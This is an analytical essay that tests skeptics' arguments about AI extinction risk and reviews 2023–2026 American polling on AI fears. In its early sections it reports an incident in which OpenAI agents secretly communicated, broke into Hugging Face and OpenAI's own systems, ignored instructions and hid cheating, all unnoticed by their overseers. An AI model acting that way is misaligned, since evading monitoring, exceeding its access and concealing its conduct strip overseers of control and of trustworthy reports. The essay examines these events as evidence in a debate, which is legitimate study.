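In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes extinction risk seriously, recalls a 2022 argument about what AI models can do. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 later got this right. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was claiming that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids.

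People dispute some of these achievements. According to the Los Angeles Times, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes has more or less accused OpenAI of plagiarizing his group's work, possibly because the group used an OpenAI system as a tool. OpenAI denies it but says it can't rule out that anonymized user data helped improve its models. A biologist in Copenhagen makes a similar complaint about an enzyme system that Anthropic says Claude discovered. If the complaints are right, the models really were recombining other people's ideas. But software that can recombine ideas at that level can do a lot, some of it harmful.

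The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is better evidence. Singal describes it in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a swarm of agents that should have had no contact with one another. The agents found a way to communicate, coordinated, and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't notice any of this until Hugging Face told it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors are skeptical of extinction talk, adds that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating.

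Skeptics answer that poor safety practices caused these incidents. The Los Angeles Times columnist says that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the hack, and that AI systems are still under their handlers' control. He quotes Melanie Mitchell, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that the year's incidents came from weak oversight and engineering flaws, which known security practices can reduce, and that AI-enabled hackers used familiar methods faster or more skillfully.

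They are largely right about the causes. "Under control" is harder to accept, because OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. Blaming the engineers doesn't make the software harmless. Refineries are dangerous even when an explosion is the fault of managers who skipped the inspections.

People can also do harm with a model that has no aims of its own. GZERO Media reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships, China used it to watch the Uyghur minority, and military researchers tried to use it to make biological weapons.

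So the "can't be dangerous" claim is false, but causing extinction would take much more. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a goal in a test, people found out and stepped in, and nobody died. To wipe out humanity, a system would need to have goals that conflict with our survival, keep pursuing them after people noticed, and have some means of killing billions of people who were trying to stop it. Test scores and hacking incidents are evidence about skill and careless supervision, but much weaker evidence about whether a system would meet these conditions.

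Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on one of the obstacles. Even if a superintelligent AI designs a better chip for itself, someone still has to make it, in a factory that needs a great deal of energy, specialized equipment and materials from all over the world. The usual reply is that an AI could pay, persuade or trick people into doing the physical work. Nobody knows how much it could get done this way. RAND's researchers found major obstacles on the three routes to extinction they studied but didn't find that any route was impossible, so the question of extinction risk itself is still open.

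### "Intelligence is not one scale, and being smart doesn't make anyone want power"

Pinker's best-known comparison likens fearing superintelligence to fearing that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He is making one claim about intelligence and another about motives, and one may hold up better than the other.

He thinks a mind is a collection of tools, each with its own kind of knowledge, so it makes little sense to ask when AI will pass "human-level intelligence". He adds that a machine can't learn about the world just by thinking faster, because it has to test its explanations against reality.

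Alexander replies that in practice the abilities of AI models rise together. The models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper, *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that no machine can ever be larger than a human because size isn't a single quantity. A snake, for instance, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though size can be measured in several ways.

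Pinker had already answered part of this in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, where Hanania quotes him as accepting that people's scores on different mental tests go together, and that this makes IQ useful for comparing people. But he calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to an overall rating of cars, which makes sense because a car with a more powerful engine will often have a better sound system too. But nobody can learn from the rating how an engine works, or design a supervehicle by extending it upward.

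He has a point about extrapolation, because a correlation among today's scores can't show how high the scores will go or whether a given dangerous skill will come with them. But the argument for the risk depends on systems that beat people at a few things, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, even if they are bad at others. Such systems could exist even if intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale.

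Pinker's clearest statement about motives is in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human intelligence comes with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection produced both, and that a machine designed by engineers needn't have that drive.

This is right, and most people who worry about AI agree with it. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, retells Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose owner, a stationery company, tells it to make as many paper clips as it can. The AI has no lust for power, but it turns everything into paper clips, including people, because everything contains useful material. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker has spent years arguing against the idea that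 AI would want to dominate, without engaging with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal.

The complaint is only partly fair, because Pinker does discuss the paper clip scenario. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He says they also require a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand what its owners meant.

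The part about understanding confuses knowing what someone wants with caring about it. A good tax lawyer knows exactly what the legislature intended and looks for a way around it. Similarly, a model could understand its instructions perfectly and still do whatever its training happened to reward.

The part about testing was stronger in 2018 than it is now, and Pinker has said something close to that. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter he published in September 2026, reports that he admits he underestimated language models and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. If companies are reckless, nobody can assume they will test a dangerous system properly before giving it power.

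The remaining objection is Thorstad's, that defenders of the argument haven't shown that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower everyone. So Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply ambition, but his conclusion that takeover is a fantasy is open.

### "The probabilities are guesses"

This is the skeptics' best point, and a scientist should concede most of it immediately.

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, collects some of the estimates. Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and later said only that it was "big enough to take seriously". Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things "go really, really badly", though he once said 10%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that Alexander has said both one in five and one in three.

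Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of everyone within a decade, while Amodei's estimate has no date and its wording could cover disasters that most people survive.

Insurers can trust a probability because they have thousands of past cases, and weather forecasters can because they can check how often it rained when they said it would. Nobody has comparable evidence for human extinction. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the extinction forecasts guesswork that only looks mathematical because it is expressed as a percentage. In a 2023 message reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains of long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another".

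Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes the more specific complaint that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields it would have to come from. This is hard to answer, because a forecast that AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus is partly a forecast about virology and public health, and years of training language models don't prepare someone to make it.

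But a risk that nobody can quantify isn't necessarily low, because calling it low is also an estimate. Big Technology recognizes this, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and also saying it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely. The Los Angeles Times columnist overlooks it when he rejects the threat outright.

Being unsure about a probability doesn't push it toward zero. Suppose a scientist thinks the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 20% and has no idea which. Her overall chance is

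0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

which is about ten times the lower figure. The numbers are invented. They show only that the bad possibility keeps counting until somebody gives her a reason to drop it.

A skeptic can reply that this makes it too easy for people who worry about extinction to make their case. Anybody can imagine a catastrophe, say the chance might be 20%, and demand action. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths, and that arithmetic would justify spending money to prevent any imagined catastrophe that is bad enough.

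That's a reasonable worry, and more arithmetic won't remove it. It is more useful to argue about the reasons for each step. The Breakthrough Journal writers, who have spent much of their careers criticizing predictions of environmental doom, likewise say that people should examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. The probabilities are guesses, but concluding from this that the risk is low is also a guess.

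### "The warnings are marketing"

The strongest version of this claim about motives is that people at AI companies may believe the warnings and also find them useful, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

The promise of AGI certainly attracts money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that AGI's supposed power to transform society is central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. The Los Angeles Times column applies the idea to Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of "existential risks to humanity". The columnist guesses that the warning reflects ordinary prudence, "doom-bragging", or a wish to distract from the company's losses. Prudence alone may explain it, since investors can sue over serious risks that a prospectus leaves out.

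Others think the warnings are terrible marketing. Smith compares them to a door-to-door salesman's pitch for a microwave that has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Big Technology points out that politicians have responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify selling shares to the public. It adds that the people who speak out may benefit through podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups.

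None of these writers measures the effect, so whether the companies gain on balance is an open question. A promise of great power probably attracts investors, but it's much less clear that a threat of extinction attracts any more of them, or that the extra investment would outweigh the political trouble.

The claim that the industry made the danger up to sell products is easier to check, and it's false. O'Connell spent months interviewing worried people in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over ten years ago, when there was no chatbot to sell and AI was, as he puts it, still "basically an abstract notion". Their central figure was Bostrom. O'Connell didn't believe them then, so he has no reason to flatter them. Fiction about the danger is much older. Ball mentions the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which ends with factory-made workers wiping out humanity. Ball may be right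 that the industry exploits these old stories, but it didn't invent them.

A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its words. The Korea Times and Singal both report that OpenAI withheld its latest model in the autumn of 2026 because of safety concerns. A skeptic can answer that "too dangerous to release" is also an advertisement, and outsiders can't check whether the model was otherwise ready. Still, a company gives up revenue when it holds back a product, which it doesn't do by only talking about danger.

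Knowing people's motives wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Companies that sell smoke detectors profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. And if a profit motive discredited warnings about AI, it would equally discredit reassurance from Andreessen and Huang.

Motives matter when a reader has no other way to judge a claim. If an insider says "trust me, the risk is 10%", she should ask what he gains by saying so. Once he gives his reasons, she can check them, and his shares in the company don't affect whether they are sound.

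### "The warnings distract from present harms"

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Some people who say this don't dismiss the danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a report from Britain's House of Lords that called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers. The report accepted that a catastrophe was possible, though less likely than nearer-term harm.

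The claim is partly about values. Someone can believe that people AI is hurting today come first, whatever the odds of a later disaster, and no experiment will prove that belief wrong. The factual part of the claim is that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on ordinary readers. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as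 discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, even those who had just read the catastrophic headlines.

That is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that more for extinction means less for bias or jobs. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from seeing the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation, and the study came out in April 2025, well before that coverage. The main results are also about what people say concerns them. People can say they are worried about everything, but they have to make choices when they vote, donate or campaign.

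The study also can't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, points out that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Pinker worries about careers, and told Hanania that it was a "dubious allocation of intellectual capital" for brilliant people to devote themselves to fantastical scenarios when the world has so many real problems.

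Distraction is more plausible in these cases because legislatures and researchers have limited time. Someone could test this by comparing grants, bills and news coverage from before and after September 2026 to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew.

The two can also grow together. The Korea Times says panic is unjustified, but it calls on the US Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, clarify who pays when AI harms third parties, and fund testing of high-risk models. People who fear extinction want much the same things, so policies like these may involve little trade-off between the two.

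### "They have been wrong before"

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists ways technology was supposed to destroy civilization: nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming. Civilization has survived so far. The essay concludes that something in modern society creates a demand for such predictions, but says people should judge each one on its own reasoning.

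A long series of false alarms is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for the next one. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the only predictions anyone can collect are those that didn't come true. Some items on the list also aren't clearly false alarms. Pinker is impatient with prophets of doom, yet in Popular Science he calls nuclear war a serious and unsolved problem. He also notes that the world's nuclear arsenal has shrunk by 85%, and fear of nuclear war presumably contributed to that.

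AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when advances will come, which should make anyone wary of a confident deadline. Ball recalls that after the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, some researchers expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. It took 41 years just for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

A recent forecast will be easier to score. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write, gave 2027 as the most likely year for its breakthroughs in AI, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Pinker, writing in late November 2026, observed that 2027 was about six weeks away. He is entitled to hold the scenario to that date, but exact quotation matters here, because in the passage he quotes, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, after the breakthroughs. If 2027 passes without them, that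 will count against the forecast's timing, but it won't test the claim about extinction.

Skeptics have a poor record too, mostly in predicting what AI would be unable to do. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome the failures Marcus had found. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, but Pinker himself has admitted that he underestimated language models.

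Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". That was true at the time. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They didn't take over the lab, but anyone who now quotes Pinker's sentence as reassurance would have to explain the break-in.

Alexander infers that nobody has a good argument that AI progress will stop at any particular point, including just below human ability. That seems right, but not knowing where progress will stop doesn't justify much confidence that it will soon go far beyond human ability.

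The skeptics' mistakes about capability don't make them wrong about extinction, because predicting that models will improve is different from predicting that they will kill everybody. No one can check the extinction forecast yet, so neither side has a track record on it.

The table gives the verdicts as of late 2026. New evidence could change any of those that say "open", and some of the others.

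| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no projects to build AGI (2018) | Past | False | DeepMind and OpenAI said they were building it |
| Language models can't be dangerous | Present | False | The Hugging Face attack; reported misuse by governments |
| The 2026 incidents came from poor engineering and oversight | Past | Largely right | OpenAI failed to contain or notice its own agents |
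| Intelligence is not one scale | Concept | Open | Models' abilities rise together, but nobody knows how far that will continue |
| Intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate | Concept | Right | But a system may seek power for other reasons |
| Probabilities of doom are guesses | Present | Right | There are no past cases and no tested models |
| The risk of extinction is low | Future | Open | Ignorance doesn't favor a low number |
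| AI companies invented the danger to sell products | Past, motives | False | The warnings are older than the products |
| AI companies gain from the warnings on balance | Present | Open | Nobody cited here has weighed the gains against the political costs |
| Reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms | Present | False, at least in the short run | Three experiments found no such effect |
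| Extinction talk takes money and political attention from present harms | Present | Open | The experiments didn't study institutions |
| Present harms should come first | Values | Open | Evidence can inform this but not settle it |
| Many earlier predictions of technological doom failed | Past | Right | But each prediction needs its own check |

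## Why these arguments persuade, and how far they have moved the public

Few readers check a book claim by claim. They finish it with an overall impression, which they can easily keep after learning that one or two of the claims are false. Critics have proposed many explanations for that impression, but almost nobody has tested them on arguments about AI, so most of those below are conjecture.

### What gives the arguments their force

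Attributing AI companies' warnings to the profit motive lets people judge a technical dispute without technical knowledge. Few people can tell whether a language model might one day resist being switched off, but most know that sellers exaggerate. Near the start of the Zeteo essay, Marx doubts that AI companies are "the most trustworthy narrators of where the technology is heading". The explanation is also hard to argue against, because people who accept it can treat a company's warnings as advertising of its product's power and its reassurances as an attempt to protect sales. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about the profit motive makes people think extinction less likely.

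The everyday view of machines as tools probably makes these arguments more persuasive too. A dishwasher does what its designers intended or it breaks down, and it never wants anything. Andreessen relies on this view when he describes AI as code that people write and run. Many Americans seem to picture future AI as much like today's. In a YouGov (2026) survey from 31 March to 2 April, 26% of those asked thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28% thought it would be in ten years. Yet 54% of the whole sample said AI was at least somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people, or already had. Andreessen's argument would fit some of these expectations and contradict others, and the survey doesn't show whether reading him changes them.

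Marx compares the risk to science fiction, saying that an AI turning on its creators sounds like "the plot of a blockbuster science fiction movie". If the comparison persuades anyone, it does so by association, since most people have seen such a film and know it is fiction. In Prospect, Ball traces the story from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum suggests that misinformation about superintelligence may be so common because of its many portrayals in fiction, casual remarks by celebrities and the low profile of careful scholarship, but he didn't test these explanations. Films could just as well have the opposite effect and make the danger easier to imagine.

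Some readers may want relief. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". According to Ball, Derbyshire answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Anyone who felt the same had a good reason to click on Marcus's essay or the Los Angeles Times column, whose headlines both begin with "No". This is also conjecture, and there are two reasons to doubt that relief explains much. Only 23% of the people in YouGov's spring survey said advances in AI made them feel scared, while 54% felt cautious. Most of the skeptics also offer little comfort. Ball, for example, goes on to list job losses, disinformation and the power of the AI industry.

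Skepticism may also protect our sense of our own worth. Ball quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks that AI invites people to see themselves as machines. "What do you do when you are a faulty machine?" she asks. "Look for a better one." A writer who says that a chatbot only predicts words, while a person understands them, gives readers back some dignity. YouGov's results are compatible with this. In the spring survey, 47% of respondents thought AI was better than professionals at translating, but only 10% thought so of therapy and 8% of stand-up comedy. That could reflect a wish to keep the most human work for ourselves, but it could equally be a fair description of what AI does well.

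Distrust of technology firms may also help these arguments persuade, and polling shows that this distrust is widespread. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% have a lot. Bender speaks to those people when she tells Ball that we need other kinds of expertise "to counter the power being amassed by tech companies". But distrust doesn't make most people skeptical about extinction. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Because the two figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of the sample must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival.

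The skeptics are also often more fun to read. Pinker jokes about jet planes, Bender and Hanna have a podcast, and Marx follows "its creators" with "that's us humans". No experiment seems to have tested whether humor makes an essay about AI more persuasive, but there is some evidence on a related question, how hearing a phrase repeatedly affects people.

In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with people who accept climate science. Participants were more inclined to believe claims that fitted their views, but repetition made skeptical claims seem truer by about as much as scientific ones. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that familiar statements take less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, a short, memorable line like "It's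 just autocomplete" would benefit both from being easy to follow the first time and from being repeated. The experiments were about climate, though, and nobody has confirmed the effect for AI.

### Warnings use the same devices

Writers who warn of extinction also use short, memorable lines. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts its argument in a title of six plain words. Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters with parables, and the middle of the book is a fictional story about an AI called Sable that gets out of control and destroys humanity. Readers who find the danger silly because it sounds like a film are responding to the storytelling, as are readers who find it believable because the story is vivid.

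Arguments about motive can also support the warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington where Senator Bernie Sanders called for stronger public control of AI. He said that a handful of very rich people make the decisions, and that their "chief goal is to achieve even more wealth and more power". Sanders expects recklessness from the same greed that leads Marx to doubt the warnings.

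Warnings about AI can also appeal to people's sense of self-worth. The myth of genius that Ball describes flatters the engineers who warn about AI, because it implies that only a genius could build something that dangerous. A frightening book can also offer relief by telling readers what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the race for superintelligence, which gives a scared reader something to support.

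Only the view of machines as tools clearly favors the skeptics. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue against it, and do so by saying that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them part by part.

So a scientist gains little by pointing out that a skeptical author tells good stories or appeals to distrust. Readers may well have formed their own views in the same way.

### Concern about extinction since 2023

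The best series of polls comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). The figure for 2024 comes from the trade site MarketingProfs, which reported only the share who were concerned.

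| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 40% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 47% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | – |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 38% |

Public concern fell by ten points in about twenty months and then recovered. YouGov had already noticed a rise during 2025. By the spring of 2026, after three years of faster progress in AI and books on both sides of the debate, concern was almost exactly where it had started.

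In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own knowledge, but it doesn't fit the idea that the fear comes mainly from people who have never thought about AI.

None of these surveys asked whether the danger is exaggerated. The closest measure is the share of respondents who are not concerned. This is a poor substitute because it includes people who think extinction is impossible, people who think it is a century away, and people who accept that the risk is real but don't worry about it.

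Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) shows that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) also reported a sudden rise that year in the share of people in Britain who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov had been asking the question for six years.

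The American totals have held steady, but the parties have switched places. In 2023, Pew found Republicans more concerned than Democrats, by 59% to 46%. By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

Worry about extinction has split in a similar way, but only because liberals have become more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, nearly unchanged from 45%.

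### How the question changes the answer

Coxon's resignation set off a burst of polling, and the headline numbers differ widely. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reported a survey of voters for the magazine The Argument, taken before the resignation. The news site Politico commissioned another in the week after it, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes in detail. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample size and dates of Quinnipiac's poll.

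| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | US adults | There is a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
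| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The dates explain some of the spread, but they can't explain all of it. The ABC poll came last and has the second-lowest figure.

Poll results depend a good deal on whether pollsters ask about likelihood or concern. Someone can be concerned about a house fire while thinking it very unlikely, and the two lowest figures come from polls where respondents had to call extinction likely or the risk high. Quinnipiac also set a low bar by asking whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which includes remote possibilities and threats that fall short of extinction.

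The answer options matter too. YouGov let people say they were unsure, and 18% did. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's sample fell outside its four answers. Leaving out the unsure respondents raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap.

In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that YouGov's wording probably biases the result. Asking people how concerned they are does suggest there is something to be concerned about, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer for someone without an opinion.

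Another YouGov result supports the suspicion that these answers don't reflect settled beliefs. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. That figure should be well above the figure for AI, since "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons, and in April 2023 YouGov had found at least four other possible causes of extinction that worried more people than AI did. Instead, it was four points lower than the figure YouGov got for AI a few weeks later. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if people were answering from settled beliefs, it is hard to explain why the figure for "a technology" wasn't much higher.

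The way a headline groups poll answers also affects how worried the public appears. In Politico's poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these up and reported that 63% think AI "could destroy humanity one day". It could have left out the moderate group and reported 37%.

The public worries much more about something like the loss of human control than about extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 80% of respondents were concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Neither question describes a permanent loss of control over the future, but a skeptic who convinces someone that AI won't kill everybody hasn't addressed this worry.

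### Support for regulation

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI, whatever they think about extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it.

People agree less about stopping AI development. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause and 31% supported carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When a poll has no middle option, some people who want AI to slow down presumably choose a pause.

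These results are all from 2026, and the questions differ, so they can't show whether support has grown since 2023.

Polls show that support for regulation doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation but only 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 30% wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, compared with 33% for AI agents acting on their own. A skeptical book could convince every reader that extinction risk is exaggerated and still leave most of them in favor of strict rules, which several of the critics would welcome.

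Concern about AI also has very little effect on people's politics. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2% did both. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed a similar gap on climate change, where more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had seen no great surge of votes.

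This makes belief hard to measure. A voter may say in a survey that AI extinction is likely and otherwise live as if the skeptics were right. A skeptical author who persuaded her might change only her survey answer.

### Whether skeptical works moved anyone

The timing of changes in public concern can't show whether these books affected it, because too much else was going on. Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, and *AI Snake Oil* came out in 2024. But concern rose again in 2025, when Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* and Becker published *More Everything Forever*, even though both books call the risk exaggerated.

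Skeptical books also have too few readers to produce a change that polls could detect. The United States has about 265 million adults, so if 100,000 of them read a skeptical book and all stopped worrying about extinction, the national figure would drop by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. The margin of error in YouGov's spring survey was 3.8 points, about a hundred times as large.

A president has a much larger audience than any of these authors. By October, a few weeks after Trump's first "hoax" post, the ABC poll found that 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, against 40% of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in the Economist's poll of 18 to 21 September, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious. These polls do not establish that Trump caused the gap, because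 Pew had already found the parties moving apart in June, three months before his post, and neither later poll has an earlier result for the same question.

Even the flat trend in conservatives' concern is ambiguous. Perhaps nothing moved them, or perhaps the events of 2025 and 2026 raised their concern, as they seem to have done with liberals, while Trump, Sacks and others lowered it by the same amount. We can't tell which from polls, because polls can't measure what conservatives would have thought without the skeptics.

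Polls can't show the direction of influence either. If people who have read Marx's essay are less worried than average, the essay may have reassured them, or they may have read it because they already agreed. Sometimes the relevant attitudes already existed. The public, for example, was uneasy about AI before most people had heard of Coxon. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found 80% of Americans concerned about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March despite Coxon and everything that followed.

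An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning what people read. The closest one is about climate change. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) asked why people remain misinformed when experiments keep finding that accurate information corrects their beliefs. They surveyed the same Americans in four waves, 2,898 of whom completed the last one, and randomly varied what each person read about climate change. Some articles covered the science. Later ones included opinion pieces that cast doubt on it and news coverage of the political fight over it.

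Right after reading science coverage about climate change, people held more accurate beliefs and gave more support to government action, even if they were Republicans or rejected human-caused climate change. These gains faded with time, and Nyhan and colleagues report that a skeptical opinion piece could also cancel them. Coverage of the fight between the parties didn't have that effect. Porter told GW Today (*Study*, 2022) that the benefits were "all but eliminated" after people read the skeptical articles. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to voice disbelief in the scientific consensus after reading those articles.

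The order of events resembles that of September 2026, when the skeptical essays followed alarming news. So it's plausible that such essays undo some of a warning's effect on people who read both, but also that much of the effect would have worn off without them.

But Nyhan and colleagues could measure accuracy because climate science has established answers. Nobody can check whether a reader who becomes less worried about AI extinction after reading Marcus is now less accurate about the risk. She may have corrected an overreaction. The study also tested articles, and someone who spends ten hours with a book she chose herself may react quite differently, in either direction.

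No published experiment appears to have measured people's beliefs after they read a skeptical book or essay about AI extinction. The headline experiments on distraction used warnings and found that these raised concern, at least for a short time. Researchers don't yet know whether a skeptical text lowers concern, by how much, or for how long.

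## Why expert rebuttals often fail with lay audiences

A reader who finishes a skeptical book and looks up what experts think will find widely different estimates of the risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy, who has catalogued the skeptics' arguments, puts it at 99%. A scientist who answers the book speaks for one position in that range, and readers who notice this have a fair reason to withhold judgment until the experts agree.

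### No consensus to cite

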